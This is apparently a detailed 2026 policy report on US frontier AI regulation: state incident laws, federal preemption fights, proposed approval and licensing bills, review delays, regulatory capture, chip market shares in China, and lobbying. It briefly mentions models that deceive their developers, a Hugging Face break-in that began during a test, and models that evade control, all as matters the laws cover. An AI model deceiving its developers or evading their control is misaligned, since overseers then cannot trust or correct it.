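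The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. In California, a developer must report losing control of a model or having its weights stolen under those headings only if someone is hurt. The state laws also cover models that deceive their developers, but California excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test and is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

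None of the three laws is a release licence, since a developer only has to publish certain information by the day of release.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override (preempt) state laws. In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee proposed making federal broadband grants conditional on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The committee hoped that tying the moratorium to grants would satisfy the Senate's limits on what a budget bill can contain. The full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

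President Trump tried a similar approach without Congress. In December 2025 he issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with AI laws it considered onerous. The order put pressure on states but could not cancel their laws. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

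The White House also lobbied state lawmakers. In February 2026 it declared itself "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill in Utah that resembled SB 53 but also made developers plan for risks to children. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports that AI companies did not seem particularly worried about it. A month later the White House repeated its call for a national standard and warned of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). The three frontier laws do not conflict, because a company can satisfy them all by following the strictest, though some of the states' many other AI laws may.

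In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI, but not how people use it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three frontier laws. Trahan's office said it would also override a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarks, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state law.

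Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its narrower override barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. These are the main subjects of the three state laws. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were considering a separate bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

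Trahan changed course on 19 November. Under her revised summary, the federal law would set a minimum standard and override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Transformer had predicted this shift in May, when the Illinois legislature passed SB 315. It argued that supporters of regulation would not give up strong state laws for a weak federal one, so with each new state law they would demand more in return for an override.

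A floor is hard to apply because a state law can be stricter than the federal law in one respect and looser in another. The July version of FRONTIER gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same as New York, and counts a theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt. California's 15-day deadline would be weaker, but its whistleblower protections would be stronger. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July version for having none. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole laws or individual clauses.

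### Approval proposals in 2023 and 2024

Licensing had support in Washington in 2023. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly called for licences for powerful models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues outlined a narrower system in which a developer would need a licence before releasing a very large model. The government would consider only whether the model had adequate safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Neither proposal became law.

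California came closest to a binding limit on releases with SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but let them judge that risk themselves. The Carnegie Endowment found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

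Interest in an approval system returned after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had previously dismissed warnings about national security risks from AI. The new proposals share some features with the old ones, but the people proposing them have now seen the government suspend one model and delay another without a statute written for the purpose.

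### Four federal proposals

The table compares the three main bills and a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress. It draws on *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which covers the July version of FRONTIER; *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026); and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026).

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | On what ground | Timing | Stronger state laws |
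|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Any stage; orders last 45 or 90 days | Barred new state duties in July; kept in November |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Developer lacks approval | Before release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger | Before release; emergency orders almost at once | Kept |
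| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | After the government proves its case | Some overridden |

FRONTIER would license the organisations that check developers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a dangerous model, but it would not require approval for each model. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Such a risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

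The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, so the two together could last

45 + 90 = 135 days

before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. Each order would have to explain its basis and what would end it. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington.

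In the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, these rules would have required Lutnick to explain how the model might contribute to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That would have been difficult if the flaws the model found were as minor as Anthropic said. But a provisional order could have lasted longer than the actual 18-day suspension, so the appeal might still have come too late to matter.

The compute threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is also a weakness. The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise that number but not lower it. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations. The Secretary could not use the bill's emergency power against a model below the threshold, however dangerous it was.

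Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe only this one of the three bills as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before every release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. However, it would make it unlawful for a company to release an advanced model without consent, which OpenAI could lawfully have done with GPT-5.6.

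The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before the company used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Testing before internal use could have covered the prototype in the Hugging Face incident if the law treated a capability test as internal use. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Its sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" and emergency orders only for a serious and immediate danger. Most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, which is a long time given that Anthropic released three flagship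 models in five months.

Anthropic's draft gives the government the least power. Officials would have to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved because it had lost access to Fable without a hearing. The company said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

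None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. They can pass bills through the House from January, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes there and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump prefers "self-policing", and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts an uphill battle. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

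### The argument for approval in statute

The government already influences releases, so the practical question is often whether approval follows published rules. A statute could specify what developers must show, how long a decision will take, who will make it and where to appeal. OpenAI knew none of this for certain when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Published criteria would also help a company that had quarrelled with the government, because it could cite the approval of a rival with similar test results.

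A statute would also bind unwilling companies. Schiff argues that voluntary commitments are hard to sustain because a company that slows down for safety can fall behind its competitors, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A common rule would slow them all down. This argument is weaker when the competitors are foreign, especially if they publish open weights.

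In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards written by the government, not the companies. They also asked for mandatory independent evaluations and federal minimum requirements that states could exceed. An audit against a company's own framework, like the one in Illinois, would not meet the demand for government-written standards.

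With one responsible body, developers would not have to negotiate with several offices that can each delay a release, but the bills in Congress would put different bodies in charge. FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would give the role to the Commerce Department, while the American AI Security Act, a bipartisan House bill from November, would give the main review to the NSA. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. If Congress passed one bill from each group, developers would face several approvers by law.

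The AI Kill Switch Act may be drafted too narrowly to cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, but according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others.

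### Delay

An approval system can work only as fast as its reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose each releases a new or substantially changed model every two months, and a review occupies one team for 30 days:

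5 × 6 × 30 = 900 team-days a year

900 / 365 ≈ 2.5 teams

With two teams, the agency could complete about 24 of the 30 reviews in a year. The other six would wait, adding three months to the queue each year.

A deadline can prevent this. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and lets the developer release the model if the government misses the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This protects developers from delay, but if the agency is understaffed, the six extra models in the example would reach the public without a complete review. Congress could charge developers fees to pay for more reviewers, as FRONTIER does to cover the cost of registration.

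Supporters of a quick informal review can reasonably object that OpenAI waited only 13 days for GPT-5.6, much less than the 60 days this bill allows. But 60 days is a maximum, and nothing guarantees that the next informal review will take only 13. A law could also allow a shorter review for small changes to a model that the agency had already tested.

### Capture

Regulators may come to serve the companies they regulate. AI companies know more about their models than officials do, and officials may hope to work for these companies later. An approval system also gives existing companies a reason to press for requirements that only they can afford, which may shut out competitors.

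FRONTIER includes rules meant to protect the independence of outside checkers. A compliance auditor and a developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. The organisations that assess the largest developers would need a licence, and would lose it if they failed to identify serious weaknesses in models they had verified. Congress's audit office would report each year on their independence from the industry.

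However, the developer would still choose and pay its own assessor. An assessor known for being strict could lose clients, and there would be few potential clients because this requirement applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent while there are so few developers. Government testing, which is close to the SAFE AI Act's approach, would move the risk of capture to the government, and Nvidia's part in shaping the H200 conditions shows that this risk is real. Publishing the standards and the reasons for each decision would make favouritism by either kind of tester easier to detect.

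### Free speech

The US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. A developer could argue that a model's code, weights or answers are speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licences for encryption source code were unconstitutional, partly because officials had too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, but it shows how a challenge to AI approvals might begin.

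Supporters can answer that approval would concern what a model can do, such as help someone attack a power grid, and not which opinions it expresses. That differs from China's tests for "core socialist values". The distinction is less clear for a model that explains how to make a weapon, because the danger lies in the content of its answers.

Where a model's answers are speech, careful procedure would make an approval law easier to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a state could review films before release only if the censor bore the burden of proof and decided quickly, and a court then ruled promptly. Anthropic's draft fits these conditions best, because the government must go to court first. FRONTIER puts the burden of proof on the Secretary but makes the developer start the appeal. A licensing law with vague standards and no deadline would be the hardest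 to defend, and unpublished rules give a court even less to review.

### Error by a single regulator

When one body makes the final decision, its mistakes can also affect every developer. CAISI could misunderstand a new kind of risk and let every developer pass the same inadequate test, or it could be too cautious and delay them all. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an office the bill creates in a single line among its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write several sets of rules.

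Congress could have several organisations test a model using different methods, and make one official responsible for the decision after considering all their findings. This would keep much of the benefit of independent reviews without giving each reviewer a veto. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a similar idea from Senator Maria Cantwell, who wants both government and independent experts to test models continuously, with audits before release.

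State laws can provide another check if Congress leaves them in place. For example, a state audit might find that a company ignored its own safety plan after a federal tester approved the model. Courts can correct a wrongful refusal but are less useful when a regulator misses a danger, because people outside the agency may not know enough to sue before the harm occurs.

### Would the bills replace the existing controls?

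FRONTIER comes closest to replacing an existing control. The July version would be the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still act on other grounds. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain its models, and a later secretary could do the same without claiming that a catastrophe was near. The provision would not apply to models below the compute threshold.

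MONITOR would make the voluntary review largely redundant, since developers would need formal approval. It would add another layer of regulation if the Commerce Department kept its export powers over the same models. A developer could then obtain approval, launch the model and receive an is-informed letter three days later. To prevent this, Congress could specify that an approved model needs no other federal permission unless officials find new evidence of danger.

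The SAFE AI Act would also make the voluntary review unnecessary once the Act's evaluators were working inside the companies, but for the first 18 months the review would probably continue alongside the new emergency orders. Anthropic's draft could replace more of the government's present power than the other proposals if it made a court order the only way to stop a release. Its value would then depend on how quickly a judge could understand technical evidence, some of it classified.

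The three main bills would also leave stronger state laws in force, so developers would still have to file reports with the states. A federal licence to release a model would not cover the chips that run it, so a company could still need a BIS licence to equip a data centre abroad.

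## Effects on market structure

In China, export licences and import approvals have ended one supplier's near-monopoly in AI chips. The effects of permits on cloud computing and frontier models are harder to detect.

### Chip suppliers in China

Nvidia's former chief executive said the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before US export controls, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The table shows later estimates by the research firm IDC, which counts chips shipped, regardless of their price or power. The 2025 figures are from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, and the 2026 figures are from Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

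| Supplier | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| AMD | 4% | Not stated |
| All Chinese suppliers | 41% | Not stated |
| Huawei | Not stated | 28% |
| T-Head, owned by Alibaba | Not stated | 7% |
| Cambricon | Not stated | 5% |
| Kunlunxin, owned by Baidu | Not stated | 4% |
| Hygon | Not stated | 3% |

The named suppliers account for 81 per cent of the market in 2026, which leaves 19 per cent for AMD and all other suppliers. AMD's share was probably still small, because none of the AMD chips in BIS's published licence records had shipped by mid-May.

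A widely repeated forecast from the brokerage Bernstein is much worse for Nvidia. According to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), Bernstein expected Nvidia to end up with 8 per cent of the market in 2026, AMD with 12 per cent and Huawei with about half. IDC's shipments already contradict the figure for Nvidia, at least if both firms count chips. IDC recorded about 4 million chips in 2025 and expects growth of 19 per cent in 2026:

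4,000,000 × 1.19 × 0.08 ≈ 381,000 chips

IDC estimated that Nvidia had shipped 678,000 chips by the end of June. Few of them can have been H200s, which made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or at most about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. IDC did not say which products made up the rest, or whether it had counted smuggled chips.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding up the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Nvidia's old share alone would contribute 95² = 9,025. The six known shares in 2026 give

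34² + 28² + 7² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 2,039

and the remaining suppliers could add no more than 19² = 361. The market has therefore become much less concentrated, but buyers have paid for it. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Eight H200s at $27,000 each come to $216,000. A server contains other expensive parts, but much of the difference is probably rent that went to intermediaries.

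### American controls and Chinese purchasing rules

US controls account for most of the early decline. Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66 per cent in 2024, before Beijing imposed its main restrictions on buying American chips. In April 2025 Washington also stopped sales of the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Quartz (2026). In November 2025 AMD was still waiting for a US licence to sell its MI308, according to Techzine's *AMD is breaking records, but Wall Street is wary of margins* (2025), so US controls explain much of its low share that year.

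Chinese policy became more important after Washington licensed the H20 again. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that sizeable Chinese orders "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China (transcript reposted by climateerinvest, 2025).

The H200 gives a rough measure of the Chinese restrictions, because Washington allowed sales that Beijing then held up. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Suppose they had entered China in the first half of the year, on top of the 2,008,000 chips that IDC counted. If they displaced no other chips, Nvidia's share would have been

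(678,000 + 600,000) / (2,008,000 + 600,000) ≈ 49 per cent

If each had replaced a rival's chip, it would have been

(678,000 + 600,000) / 2,008,000 ≈ 64 per cent

On these assumptions, Beijing's restrictions reduced Nvidia's market share by between 15 and 30 percentage points. The estimate may be too high, because Nvidia might not have had that many chips ready by June. The size of the stockpile is also uncertain. At $27,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia booked only $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the quarter to October. Either the sources overstated the stockpile or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of it as sold.

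The effects of the two governments' policies cannot be fully separated, because each government responded to the other. American controls gave Beijing a strong reason to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, but Beijing also had its own industrial ambitions and might have favoured Huawei anyway.

Chinese chipmakers have used the protected demand to grow. Nine of the 11 that IDC tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026. Revenue at Moore Threads, a smaller maker of graphics processors, rose 147 per cent to 1.74 billion yuan, and the company nearly broke even, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Alibaba said in August that more than 650 outside customers were using Alibaba chips through its cloud service, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). Success abroad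 would be better evidence that these companies can compete without protection. DIGITIMES, a technology research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to have only about 13 per cent of the world market in 2026.

Nvidia can afford the loss. Its total revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company's latest forecast assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

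### Cloud computing

The American licence exemptions for chips sent to the UAE and Malaysia favour the largest US cloud providers.

Suppose a Malaysian company waits four months for a licence, which an American competitor would not need, to install 5,000 chips that it could have rented out 80 per cent of the time at $2.50 an hour. The lost revenue is

5,000 × 24 × 120 × 0.8 × $2.50 = $28.8 million

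While the company waits, it saves some electricity, but an American competitor can sign up its customers, who may stay for years.

Nvidia's worldwide sales do not show a shift towards the largest providers. In the quarter to October 2026, its data-centre sales to hyperscale customers, the companies that run the biggest data centres, rose by 71 per cent from a year earlier to $60.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses rose by 195 per cent to $47.5 billion. These growth rates imply that the hyperscale share fell from about 69 to 56 per cent.

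But this is weak evidence about the effect of export licences, because much of the growth was in the United States, where nobody needs one. Some smaller cloud providers also depend on the largest ones. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, earned 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. A better test would be to track market shares in the UAE and Malaysia over the next few years, since both exemptions date from the second half of 2026.

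India's subsidised rentals and the EU's gigafactory contracts give some help to smaller and newer providers. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under its rules for dominant digital platforms. European competition policy could therefore restrain the same companies that American export rules favour.

### What a model review costs

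When a model must be reviewed before release, the developer pays to prepare for the review and loses revenue during the delay. Suppose a review lasts 30 days and costs $1 million in staff time and computing, and that a new model would earn a large laboratory an extra $5 million a day and a small one an extra $50,000 a day.

| | Large laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
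| Preparation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Revenue lost during the delay | $150 million | $1.5 million |
| Total cost | $151 million | $2.5 million |
| Cost as a share of annual revenue | 0.8% | 5% |

The large laboratory loses 60 times as much money, but the small one loses more than six times as large a share of its revenue. The small one may also need the income to pay its staff. *OPEC for Tokens?* (divergentcompute, 2026) makes a similar argument, calling a 30-day review "a rounding error" for a laboratory with a Washington office and "a wall" for a small one.

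However, most small laboratories do not face this cost, because the White House framework covers only models with state-of-the-art capabilities and the heaviest state duties start at $500 million in revenue. A small company would face it if it suddenly reached the frontier, as an efficient developer might. A revenue threshold can also discourage companies just below it from growing, though a company that expects to double its sales is unlikely to hold back just to avoid writing a safety report.

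A review of a developer's model can hurt small companies that build products on it if larger competitors get early access, as they might have in the GPT-5.6 preview.

The White House framework excludes open models, so it places no burden on open-weight developers. *OPEC for Tokens?* is therefore wrong to describe the review, at least in its present form, as "a moat against open-weight releases". If a law covered open models, a regulator would have reason to demand much more evidence before release, because developers cannot withdraw published weights.

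Supporters of approval point out that few companies can afford to train a frontier model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for an approval system, counts this as an advantage because the regulator would have few models to review. The small number of companies also means that a $1 million review would keep few out. But review periods can grow. According to the same proposal, Congress gave US drug regulators 60 days to reject an unsafe drug in 1938, and in 1962 it extended this to 180 days.

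### Evidence from other industries

Drug regulation offers the closest long record of an approval system. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas studied how American drug companies fared after the 1962 reform, using British companies for comparison. Small companies' research became far less productive. Large companies' research became moderately less productive, but they more than made up for it with extra sales because they faced less competition.

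The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that large companies can get faster approvals even from a regulator that cares only about the public. In his model, the regulator learns about a company each time it reviews one of the company's products, so it needs less new evidence to approve the next. The same could happen with AI, where testers already know OpenAI's and Anthropic's models well.

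*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Ariel Stern, 2017) found that the first company to enter the market with a new type of high-risk medical device waited 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer for approval than later entrants. Small firms were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, and waits became shorter once the regulator published objective guidelines.

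Stern's result on guidelines probably carries over to AI, since a developer can prepare better for a test it knows about. A similar disadvantage for pioneers would mostly hurt large laboratories, because they usually reach new capabilities first. Size effects are probably smaller in AI than in drugs, because clinical trials take years, while the American model reviews have taken weeks. But a month's delay matters more for a model, which a competitor may surpass within months, than for a drug, which can sell for decades.

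*The Regulation of Entry* (2002), by Simeon Djankov and colleagues, examined a more general barrier, the official steps needed to open a standard small company, in 85 countries. On average, opening one took about 10 steps, 47 business days and fees worth 47 per cent of income per person. Canada required two steps and the Dominican Republic 21. Countries with more steps had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but did not have better public or private goods.

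The study compares countries, so weak government could have caused both the paperwork and the corruption. It also covers ordinary businesses, which rarely endanger people outside the business, so it is a better guide to the many permits a data centre needs than to a safety test of a dangerous model.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, imposed duties on companies without requiring approval. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services. A week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. Sites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. The overall effects had disappeared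 by the end of 2018, but those in advertising lasted.

Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on entry. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps left after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

The American frontier laws should discourage far fewer small firms from entering than the GDPR did, because the GDPR applied to small firms too. The GDPR's effect on concentration among suppliers seems more likely to recur. A bank that is unsure whether its AI supplier complies with the law may choose the best-known one, even if the law exempts the smaller competitor. However, most of the increase in concentration among web suppliers disappeared quickly, so researchers should not judge the result too early.

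### Lobbying records

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported their highest quarterly spending on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. The 2025 figures in the table are from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* for Nvidia and from divergentcompute for Anthropic and OpenAI. The 2026 figures are from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

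| Spending, $ million | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.9 | – | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 3.13 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Nvidia's figures are not strictly comparable with the others, because the company uses a definition of lobbying from tax law. All three spend much less than Meta, which reported $7.1 million in the first quarter alone, according to Fortune (2026).

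*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* argues that Washington rewarded the big spenders, citing the reversal on chip sales to China as an example. But Nvidia, which got the reversal, spent less than a fifth of what Meta did on lobbying in 2025. The administration also had other reasons for the reversal, including the hope of slowing Huawei.

The disclosures are weak evidence of influence for other reasons too. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company can list a bill without disclosing which parts it supports. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, but Anthropic has publicly supported tight limits on chips for China and Nvidia has opposed them. Some of their spending may therefore cancel out. Regulation can also cause lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic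 spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The government took its models offline in June, which gave the company an obvious reason to talk to officials, though its spending had already reached a record by March.

A company that spends little on lobbying may still have influence. Nvidia's third-quarter lobbying cost about 0.002 per cent of its revenue, but lobbying filings omit items such as its $25 million pledge for the White House ballroom.

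### Regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that usually industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. They may want subsidies, fixed prices or limits on substitutes, but above all they want the state to keep out new competitors. On this theory, established companies should welcome a permit system or help design it, and then gain more from weaker competition than they spend on compliance.

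Stigler's theory would be wrong about a particular AI rule if the dominant companies bore most of its cost and their competitors gained. US chip controls are an example, since they shut Nvidia out of much of the Chinese market and helped Huawei. The later exceptions to the controls fit the theory better, because Nvidia lobbied for the H200 decision and helped shape its conditions.

China's purchasing rules also partly fit a form of capture that Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation*, in which a government writes local rules that hinder imports and favour domestic industry. Chipmakers such as Huawei gain protected customers, and data centres pay for slower chips. However, a government that feared being cut off from foreign chips might write the same rules without any pressure from Huawei.

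So far, the American model reviews provide little support for the idea that large AI companies use regulation to their advantage. The government took Anthropic's models off the market and delayed OpenAI's, and OpenAI publicly objected. Small laboratories faced no such action. Both companies commented on the draft framework, but any company that expected to be subject to it might have done the same. The industry also failed to get Congress to block state AI laws, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from both companies about safety incidents and privacy, according to Infobae.

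*OPEC for Tokens?* proposed a test for regulatory capture before the framework was finished. Capture would look less likely if the definition of a covered model applied as firmly to the leading laboratories as to everyone else. The definition is classified, so outsiders cannot apply the test. Even a threshold set just above the smaller laboratories' models would be ambiguous evidence, because it would spare those laboratories a review now but make catching up more expensive.

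*OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such sharing could help laboratories warn one another about dangerous flaws, but it could also help them coordinate release dates or prices. The wording of any exemption would therefore be a better test of regulatory capture than the amount spent lobbying for it.

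### Did delays help Chinese models?

On 30 June 2026, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* warned that the new American limits could "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in selling models abroad. Customers who lost access to Fable for 18 days had a reason to look for another supplier.

Chinese models were gaining users rapidly well before the US government delayed any release. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Chinese open-weight models' weekly share rose from as little as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. These figures overstate the change in the whole market because OpenRouter's users can switch models unusually easily.

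The direct effect of the delays was probably small. If customers choose a supplier once a year, at dates spread evenly over the year, the share who chose during the Fable suspension was

18 / 365 ≈ 5 per cent

Most of them could still have bought another American model. Any effect from the fear of future suspensions would be hard to distinguish from the effects of low prices and better Chinese models. A convincing study would compare usage before and after 12 June 2026 in countries and industries that relied on Fable to different degrees, but no public study has done this.

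### Did delays hold up prices?

*OPEC for Tokens?* also suggests that reviews support prices by delaying better models, much as oil producers support prices by limiting output. In its own price series, the cost of using a model of a given capability had been falling about fiftyfold a year, but fell only about 6 per cent in the first part of 2026.

The timing does not fit. The first American limit on a model came on 12 June. If prices had kept falling at the earlier rate from January, then by the end of May they would have stood at

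50^(−5/12) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 per cent of their level at the start of the year. Prices were still at 94 per cent when the essay appeared, before August. Unless they had fallen steeply by May and then risen almost fivefold, nearly all the slowdown came before the reviews.

The essay lists other possible causes, including hardware costs and a change in what customers buy. It claims there is a growing glut of computing capacity, and so treats rising H100 rental prices as suspicious. But Nvidia's surging sales suggest strong demand, which would raise both chip rents and the cost of running models. A review could still have kept prices up for the few weeks it held back a cheaper model. To measure that effect, researchers would need daily prices for comparable models around each delayed launch.
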